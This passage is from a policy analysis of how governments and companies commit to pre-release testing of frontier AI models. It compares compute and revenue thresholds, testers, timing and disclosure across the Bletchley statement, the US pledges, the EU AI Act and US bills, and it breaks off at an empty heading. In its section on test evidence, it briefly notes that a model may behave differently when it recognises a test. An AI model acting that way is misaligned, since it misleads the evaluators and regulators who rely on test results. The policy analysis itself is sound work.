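# Defining a comparable national commitment to test frontier AI models before release

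## What a national testing commitment says, and when two can be compared

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a network or work towards a weapon. Several governments have therefore committed, through laws, pledges and agreements with companies, to have these models tested before release. These commitments sound similar, but the testing arrangements behind them differ greatly.

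Suppose the ministers of two invented countries, Aldria and Berrin, both promise to "test frontier models before release". Aldria's law covers any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a state laboratory must have the model for 30 days before anyone outside the company uses it. Berrin's rule starts at 10^26 operations and leaves the testing to the developer, at any time before public launch. A company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in both countries. Both ministers have kept their promise, although Aldria's laboratory examines the model for a month and Berrin doesn't require anyone to examine it.

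### What a test consists of

No natural boundary separates frontier models from the rest, so each government has to define the category itself. Many count the arithmetic operations used in training, when a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters, or weights. This count is a rough indicator of what the finished model can do. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers foundation models (models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks) whose training, including later fine-tuning, has used more than 10^26 operations. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count, with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber skills.

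A pre-deployment test examines a frontier AI model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model structured tasks, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software. They run each task many times and compare the success rate with that of human experts, or with a level the developer has set in advance as a cause for concern. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully. Safeguard tests measure how well the protections withstand attacks, which red-teamers often supply. These protections are the model's learned refusals, the separate programs that screen requests and answers, and the monitoring of accounts.

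Capability evaluations and safeguard tests need different versions of the same model. A model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero on a hacking task however skilled it is, so testers who want to know what it could do if its safeguards failed need a copy without them. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US state testing body, CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Safeguard tests need the version that the public will get.

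A success in testing is strong evidence. If a model breaks into a replica of a company network, it has that ability, and what remains to argue about is how closely the replica resembles real networks. A failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose testers run a task *n* times, independently, and the model fails every time. The true success rate *p* could still be as high as the value at which such a run of failures would have a 5% chance of occurring:

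(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which for large *n* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So after a hundred straight failures, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who can make fifty attempts, and can tell when one has worked, would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.97^50, or roughly 78%. More runs tighten the bound, which is one reason the length of a testing window matters. But the bound applies only to the task, tools and prompts tested, and someone else may later find a better way to draw the ability out. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

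A test result also applies to only one version of a model, and developers keep changing models after release. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a new fine-tuning option or the release of weights. Testers also do not observe the harm that the commitment is meant to prevent. The same bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Testers see what a model can do in a controlled setting, and someone then has to judge how far that ability raises the risk of such an incident and whether to release the model anyway. Many pledges do not specify who makes these judgments.

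### The six parts of a commitment

For any given model, a full commitment settles six matters. The table sets them out, with the answers that Aldria and Berrin might give.

| Part | What it settles | Aldria | Berrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which models the commitment reaches | Training above 10^25 operations | Training above 10^26 operations |
| Tester | Who tests: the developer, a third-party evaluator or a state body | State laboratory | Developer |
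| Access | What testers may use: the model's answers only, versions with reduced safeguards, its internals, or company records and staff | Version with reduced safeguards | Whatever the developer's own staff have |
| Timing | Which event counts as release, and how long before it testers have the model | 30 days before first outside use | Any time before public launch |
| Effect on release | What a result can do | Release needs the state's consent | Developer decides |
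| Disclosure | Who sees the result | Government and developer | Everyone, in a published summary |

The effect on release takes one of three basic forms. Under an advisory model, the result informs the developer, who can choose whether to act on it. Under a notification model, the developer must tell the state. Under an approval model, like Aldria's, the company cannot release without consent. The event chosen in the timing row matters just as much, because a company may use a model internally for months, then share it with selected partners, and only later open it to the public or publish its weights. A government that counts only the last step as release may be testing a model that thousands of people already use.

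The same number or phrase in two texts is poor evidence that their obligations match. Executive Order 14409 and the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, both include a 30-day period. Under the order, developers may choose to give up to 30 days of access. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require a 30-day review by the NSA, which the agency could extend by another 30 days.

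### When two commitments are comparable

Two commitments are comparable when an outsider can tell from their texts which obligations each places on the same model, even if either places none. An outsider is someone without a security clearance or access to a company's confidential information, such as a foreign official or a customer. The model must be the same because general descriptions ("rigorous testing of the most advanced systems") nearly always agree, and the differences appear only when both sets of rules are applied to a particular model. The commitments of Aldria and Berrin, as the table describes them, are comparable on all six parts, although one requires far more of a developer than the other.

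Suppose Aldria replaces its figure of 10^25 with "any model on the security service's list", and the list is secret. Outsiders could no longer tell whether the law covers the company's model, even if the laboratory tested more models than before and tested them better. The answers on the other five parts would all depend on whether the model is covered.

The United States has come close to this case. The June order left coverage to a classified benchmark and told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing with developers. The White House declared the framework final on 3 August, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question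 without a public answer.

Officials have reasonable grounds for keeping benchmark tasks secret, because publishing them would let developers train their models to the test and might point attackers to the skills that officials worry about. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts part of this argument and proposes a simple check: can a developer, an enterprise customer or a member of Congress tell what makes a model covered? Under this proposal, officials could keep the red-teaming benchmarks classified but publish a computing or capability screen, updated over time, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would mostly settle which models are covered. But if officials used the screen only to select candidates and then applied a secret threshold to choose among them, outsiders would know which models might be covered but not which ones are.

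Even when a threshold is published, outsiders may not know whether a particular model crosses it, since developers do not always disclose how much computing a model took. This is a lesser problem, because comparing commitments requires a clear rule, and the facts about a particular model can come later. An outsider can still say that a model above 10^26 operations falls under one text and a model below it does not, and can compare the commitments for either case.

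Comparability is separate from both strength, meaning how much the obligations demand, and compliance, meaning whether developers and agencies do what the text requires. A statute that never required a test would be weak but very easy to compare. Berrin's companies might test with great care and Aldria's laboratory might be three years behind with its work, but neither fact would change what the two texts require.

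What a commitment's text requires and what companies do in practice are both worth knowing, and they need different evidence. The American case gives some support to the objection that practice is the better guide. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The order rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, published the argument that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Both views may be right, since a company can hand over a model because it fears the consequences of refusing, whatever the order's wording. A comparison of texts will miss that kind of pressure, but the pressure can disappear with a change of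 officials, and another government cannot hold the United States to it.

### The instruments and where they stand

Twelve instruments recur in debates about testing before release. Some bind companies, some bind nobody, and several are only proposals.

| Instrument | Legal force | Date and status at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | In force since 2 June 2026; framework final in August, still unpublished in mid-October |
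| US agreements with five developers | Voluntary | Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, on terms since renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Act binding; Code a voluntary way to show compliance | Act in force since August 2024, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; Code dates from July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Binding state law | In force since January 2026 |
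| New York RAISE Act | Binding state law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | Lawmakers passed it in May 2026 |
| UK voluntary testing | No statute behind it | State testing body dates from November 2023 |
| China's filing of generative AI services | Binding on services for the public | In force since August 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | None; federal bill | In committee since July 2026; a sponsor is rewriting it |
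| American AI Security Act | None; federal bill | In committee since November 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None; a developer's proposal | Draft |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with no enforcement mechanism | Six companies signed on 29 September 2026; first deadline 31 December |

Outside the United States, policy is fairly settled. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are law, and under the AI Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Britain relies on cooperation between developers and its AI Security Institute, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. China requires providers of certain public-facing services to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes pre-release vetting,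 calls this a government veto over AI products. That is an advocate's summary, though providers do have to go through the state before launch. China's rules apply to services and largely concern content, so a Chinese filing and a British evaluation of a model's hacking ability can both be called "testing before release" while having little in common.

American commitments are harder to define because there are so many of them. Three states have acted. California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's starts on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing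 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the Illinois bill passed.

The agreements with developers are the longest-standing federal arrangement. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* names Anthropic and OpenAI as earlier partners, bringing the total to five companies. The government's side of the agreements is less steady. The testing body, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that it had no permanent leader.

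The White House Accord is newer and looser. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, adopt safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. None of the four sets a date before release by which a model must be tested. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

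As of 2 December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Its next steps could change both the number and content of American commitments. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with a clause barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan released an outline that would preserve more protective state laws but did not release a new full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes.

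Both federal bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. If they lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain for that reason. Until one passes, a foreign official who wants to know what the United States requires of a model before release has to read a presidential order, a set of company agreements and state laws, and will find a different answer in each.

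## What the 2023 Bletchley statement and US company pledges left undefined

Governments came closest to a shared answer on 2 November 2023. At the close of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, a group of governments and developers backed a statement on testing frontier models before and after release. In July of that year, the White House had obtained pledges on red-teaming from seven American companies. Neither text has legal force. Disputes over whether developers kept their word have been hard to settle because both texts leave most of the six parts of a commitment undefined.

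### The Bletchley statement, clause by clause

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, Britain's summary, as host, of what a session concluded. It lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, and ten company names, including Amazon Web Services and xAI.

The Chinese government has no part in the testing statement, so nobody can use it to compare China's rules with those of other countries. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Chinese representatives took no part in the second day's talks, although China had backed a broader declaration on AI risk the day before. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that he had wanted China to attend and to sign that declaration, and it had done both. China's absence from the testing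 statement was not due to a lack of Chinese interest in testing, since on the first day Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a roundtable which concluded that developers must test new frontier models rigorously and in secure conditions, according to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

The statement's main wording is weak. Participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing. Its later undertakings are more specific, but Aldria and Berrin, the two invented countries, could endorse all of them and still treat the same model in opposite ways.

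The statement does not define "next generation", its phrase for the models that the collaboration concerns. Aldria could read it as whatever comes after the models now on sale, at any given time. Berrin could read it as the models expected in 2024. The text gives Berrin some support, since the first milestone for Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to be ready for models "which will be deployed next year". Only Aldria's reading would cover a model released in 2026. It is also unclear whose generation counts. The next model from Mistral, a French developer on the list, could be a new generation for Mistral and still trail what its competitors already sell.

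The Bletchley statement gives governments a role for models "developed within their countries". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. If it trained a model on computers in a third country, one government could go by the location of the research team and another by the parent's nationality, since the phrase allows both readings. If Britain went by the parent and the United States by the team, neither would take responsibility for the model. A footnote extends "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their powers, so a Mistral model might be France's responsibility or the EU's. Other governments keep whatever powers they have to protect their own citizens, but the statement gives them no part in evaluating models built elsewhere. Britain planned to go further than the clause, since most of the companies whose models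 its institute hoped to assess were American.

The Bletchley statement gives governments an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". One country could meet this by testing every model in a state laboratory, while another could write to its developers, encourage them to hire a consultant, and file the replies. "External" means outside the developer, which need not mean the state, and a government that previously had no role would increase it by sending its first letter. Governments are also to act in line with their "locally applicable legal frameworks", which may require nothing in a country without any AI law.

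Singapore, France and Germany appear in the same list of participants, but their comments in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the press release of the same day, show how much their commitments differed. Singapore's minister agreed that governments should develop the ability to test frontier models and announced joint work on evaluation tools with the British institute. The French government promised to draw on existing testing facilities and an existing national programme. The German government was "interestedly taking notice" of the new institute and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation.

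The statement comes closest to a rule in its sentence on timing, which reads that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The sentence doesn't specify who must do the testing or define deployment. Suppose a company shares a model with fifty selected customers in March, a laboratory tests it in May, and the public gets it in June. Berrin, which counts only the public launch as deployment, would record a test before deployment, while Aldria, which counts the first outside use, would record only a test after it.

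In the last undertaking, governments "will plan" to share test results with other countries where the model will be deployed, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Aldria might send a full report to every such country before release, while Berrin might send nothing, on the ground that details of a dangerous ability are never safe to pass on. The government that holds the results decides whether sharing them meets this condition, and it can most easily justify withholding the results that other countries would most need.

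The statement does not cover what happens when a test goes badly. When the institute launched, the British government explained that it would not certify any system as "safe" and would have no responsibility for release decisions, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Some months after the summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed the institute to clarify two basic terms of the agreement they had joined: how long testing would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which relays a Financial Times report.

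### The firmer versions that the public heard

Britain described the outcome in two other documents on the same day, and the descriptions do not match.

| Document | What participants did | Who tests | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing statement | "Recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing | Developers, and external evaluators whose work governments see to | Before and after deployment |
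| Chair's summary | "Agreed to" testing | States, including through safety institutes | Before release |
| Press release | Agreed "a plan" | Companies, with "a role for governments" | Before and after deployment |
| Sunak, in the press release | Reached a "historic agreement" | Governments and companies together | Before and after release |

The most important difference is between "external" and "state-led" testing. The term "state-led" comes from the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Berrin's consultant satisfies the statement but not the summary, because a consultant is outside the company but not part of the state. A reader who knew only the summary would conclude that every participating government had promised to test models itself.

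The summary is also inconsistent. In its introduction, countries and companies agree to state-led testing. A few pages later, the countries commit to develop "appropriate state-led evaluation", depending on their circumstances, while the companies agree to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, which a private evaluator could satisfy. A third passage welcomes commitments from the companies to work with the British institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing". This is the closest any of the three documents comes to a company promising to give a government a model before release, but it appears only in Britain's account of the discussions. The statement that the participants backed has no equivalent.

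UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the summit's testing agreement was voluntary or binding. The Independent reported Sunak's message that the public would no longer have to rely on technology firms "marking their own homework". The wording has since become milder. UK AISI's *First AI Safety Summit*, a short summary on its website, describes leaders and companies as agreeing on "the importance of testing".

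### The White House pledges

The American pledges of July 2023 came from companies rather than governments, and they are far more definite than the Bletchley statement about what to test. In the first of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The text names five areas that need significant attention: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber skills; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias.

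The pledges do not clearly define which models they cover. They apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and list GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the pledges cover nearly every top model the seven companies have released since. If it means the time of each release, they cover only models more powerful than all their competitors, so a company that always came second would never have to test a model. The pledges include no measure of "overall" power, so a model that is unusually good at hacking but mediocre elsewhere might or might not be covered. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, drew attention to the scope clause within days because the White House had put it in an accompanying document rather than in the headline promise.

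In September eight more companies joined (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) under a different rule. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers a model if it is more powerful than the best its own developer has produced. A model weaker than GPT-4 but stronger than anything its maker had built before would be covered if Cohere made it but not if Inflection did, although both companies signed what the White House presented as one set of commitments. The September text also asks companies to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", but a company often has to test for an ability before it can know whether the ability is relevant.

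The external part of the red-teaming involves "drawing on independent domain experts". One company could give a university laboratory the model, let it choose the tests and allow it to publish. Another could pay a biologist for two days' work on tasks the company has written, under a confidentiality agreement. Both have drawn on an expert who is not an employee. The difference matters because whoever designs the tests decides what they can find. Evaluators interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* thought that current evaluations served companies' interests better than those of the public or regulators. The institute attributes this partly to commercial incentives, which favour tests of performance and of problems that could embarrass the company.

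The pledge applies to "all major public releases", so it does not cover internal use or private access for selected customers. The red-teaming commitment also does not state that red-teaming must happen before release. That idea comes from the preamble, which says companies have a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, and from the publicity, which was firmer than the text, as at Bletchley. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for the second group, says the companies committed to testing "before their release", partly by independent experts.

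The companies commit to publish a report for each significant new public release within scope. The report "should include" the safety evaluations, to the extent that publishing them is responsible, and the results of adversarial testing "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". A developer could meet this commitment by listing every test with its success rate and the attacks that worked, or by writing only that experts had red-teamed the model and that the company was satisfied. The pledges set no deadline for the report and give no government a right to see more than the public sees.

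The US company pledges also have no clear end date. The companies intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. A developer could now argue that California's SB 53 ended them. Another could answer that one state's law, which leaves developers to design their own practices, does not cover the same issues.

### Scoring companies against the pledges

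In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored how well all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, had kept their pledges. The pledges gave no way of deciding whether a company had met them, so the researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the wording of the pledges and wrote criteria for each. For internal red-teaming, for example, a company had to distinguish internal from external work and cover at least misuse, societal risks and national security. External red-teaming had to be an organised exercise, with a description of what the outside team did, and a standing bug bounty was not enough.

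Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding press reports and leaks. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguity of the commitments as a main cause of the disagreements.

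The companies averaged 53% overall, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They averaged 35% on red-teaming. Seven of the 16 earned the point for internal red-teaming and eight for external, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI earned both. Six earned no red-teaming points, including Inflection, one of the original seven signatories. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for covering all five risk areas.

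These figures measure published evidence, which is less than what companies did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, nothing in the pledges required companies to disclose their work, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a zero may hide real testing. Adobe described internal red-teaming of its image generator but got no point because the risk areas were unclear. Some points were also easy to earn. Stability AI got its external point for taking part in a public red-teaming challenge, although the pledge concerns every major release. The line between a pass and a fail was sometimes thin: Amazon missed the point for full coverage because the researchers found no evidence of tests for self-replication or tool use, while their stated reason for awarding it to Anthropic does not mention those areas either. (Anthropic did report evaluations of autonomous replication elsewhere.)

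The scope clause also makes the scores hard to interpret. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model. If the July pledge covers only models more powerful than any others in the industry, some of those flagships were outside it, and a low score for them would not show a broken promise. The study is good evidence that most signatories could not show the public that they had done what the first commitment describes. But neither it nor any other study could establish how many were in breach without first choosing between readings that the text allows.

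### The defence of loose wording

The usual defence of these gaps is that precise wording would have prevented an agreement. The UK government's summary supports this defence, because it lists ideas that participants discussed at Bletchley and put off. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One suggestion was that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which would create "gates" before deployment. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. Each idea would have filled one of the gaps, but a negotiator dealing with ten countries, the EU and a group of competing companies could reasonably have expected to lose signatures over any of them.

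The state of the science in 2023 justified vagueness about the content of the tests, but not about who receives the model, how many days before release they receive it, or which event counts as release. Nobody knew how to evaluate these models well, and the White House text describes the subject as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Detailed test requirements would have become outdated, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try out different methods. But the participants could have fixed the other points without better science and left the methods to the evaluators, so if they did not, the reason was political.

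So the defence depends on what the loose agreements made possible, and the British case supports it less than it first seems to. Sunak announced the British institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a week before the statement, and it grew out of a government taskforce that was already at work. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, had reported in June 2023 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer British researchers early access to models. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak thanked the companies for agreeing to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had. The statement gave the institute international backing and a first task, which was worth having, but Britain would probably have had an institute and some models to test without it.

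A few months after the November 2023 agreement, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed a Politico report that Google DeepMind had given the institute its models before deployment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Others in AI policy disputed this account, and outsiders could not check it because companies do not have to reveal who has seen an unreleased model. Even if the report was right, there was no agreed text that could settle whether the three companies had broken a promise. They would have fallen short of Sunak's announcement, but under the chair's summary they could have replied that another independent evaluator had examined their models. The testing statement contains no promise by a company to hand anything over.

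The US company pledges seem more likely to have led to firmer commitments. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that allowed the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to examine their models before and after release. Wang and colleagues found no other evidence that any of the 16 signatories had shared non-public information about risks with the government. It is hard to tell how much the pledges contributed to these agreements. They may have accustomed both companies to outside testing, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only two with full marks for red-teaming, so the companies that signed the agreements were already doing the most. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether any company had changed its conduct because of the pledges. The agreements show that a developer would accept more definite terms when one agency negotiated with it alone, which weakens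 the claim that companies would only sign something vague.

Companies later made more collective pledges, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 of them signed in Seoul in May 2024, and the disputes continued. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that no rules required developers to share models for evaluation, and that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a new way. Their complaint depended on what counts as a release, which neither of the 2023 texts defines.

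## Which models must be tested

Most rules written since the Bletchley summit have replaced phrases such as "next generation" with thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a developer threshold on the company's revenue or spending, and a capability threshold on what the model can do in tests. Governments set these thresholds at different levels and combine them differently.

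| Instrument | Compute | Developer | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, as a presumption | None | Commission can designate models below the line |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue in the previous year | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million annual revenue | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | None |
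| Executive Order 14409 | None | None | Classified cyber benchmark |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the Californian law.

### Counting training operations

A language model learns from text that a computer has split into small pieces called tokens. For a model of the usual design, the number of training operations is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, lists the same figure.

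If the developer has not published those numbers, an analyst can estimate training compute from the hardware. Twenty thousand chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second and doing useful work 40% of the time, would complete about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

For many models neither set of facts is public, so Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the results of models whose compute it knows, finds the compute that a given score implies, and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

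A developer knows its own hardware and data, so it doesn't face this uncertainty, but it does have to know which operations to count. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on a main training run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The total exceeds 10^26, though neither run does alone. The FRONTIER Act and California's law both count the total, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

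The bill is less clear about models that two companies train in turn. If one company publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 10^25, the result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. This could be read to mean that the second company qualifies, although it did only about a tenth of the training, or that neither company does.

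The EU's count is broader in that a recital of the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model), while the bill does not mention synthetic data. The EU counts only floating-point operations and the bill also counts integer operations, but this rarely matters because developers train large models mostly with floating-point arithmetic.

### The two compute lines

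Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore counts as posing systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. According to the Act's text, as reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

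A company can tell early whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because it has to reserve the chips and choose the model's size before training starts. A government that uses such a threshold can therefore plan a test months before the model is finished. The threshold also leaves officials little discretion, and a company can check for itself whether its model is covered.

The Commission can also designate a model it was not notified about if it learns that the model presents systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model after six months, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The EU's rule therefore combines a compute threshold with official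 discretion, and the list lets outsiders see how officials have used that discretion.

The 10^26 threshold in California and in the FRONTIER Act has no such route. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside both, however capable it is. The bill also covers only foundation models, so a specialised model for designing proteins would fall outside it however much compute it used. This gap was still theoretical in mid-2025, when Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none that developers had disclosed.

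### Lines based on the developer

A compute threshold alone would apply equally to a university consortium and a trillion-dollar company, so American legislators added a revenue threshold. Under California's SB 53, every developer of a frontier model has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, have to write and publish a full safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Singer and colleagues count which companies to include among the choices California still has to make in implementing its law.

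The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into two tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however a company accounts for them. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers would also face assessments by government-licensed organisations.

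These tests and California's can classify the same company differently. A company that has had revenue of $20 million a year for three years, or $60 million in total, and has spent $2 billion on AI is large under the federal bill but far below California's revenue threshold. A company that brings in $600 million a year from an established software business and has spent $800 million on AI over three years is large in California but not under the bill. If both have trained models above 10^26 operations, the bill places its heavier duties on the first company, and California places its own on the second.

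The second company is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations, based partly on comments from Anthropic that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". A run three times as large could still cost far less than $1 billion, although the bill's total would also include experiments and failed runs.

The main weakness of developer thresholds is that they can miss new firms. A start-up can raise several billion dollars and train a leading model before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act has a spending threshold that could have covered such a firm, but a developer must also meet a revenue threshold, so one with $5 billion in spending and $40 million in revenue is in neither tier. The bill checks whether a company qualifies on the first day of each month, and the duty to publish a framework begins 90 days after a developer first qualifies, or a year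 after enactment if that is later. If a start-up's revenue begins with its first product, that product could be on sale for months before the duty applies.

Adding affiliates is meant to stop a large group from placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. But as introduced, the bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition covers a grandparent company but might not cover a parent that owns the developer directly. A court would probably look to the purpose of the clause, and the sponsors could easily correct the wording in their rewrite.

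Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, compute and money determine which models and developers have duties. A system's capabilities matter only afterwards, when a developer assesses its models against risk thresholds that it has set itself. Press accounts have blurred this distinction. For example, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the Act would set obligations "according to what a system can do".

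### The classified US capability line

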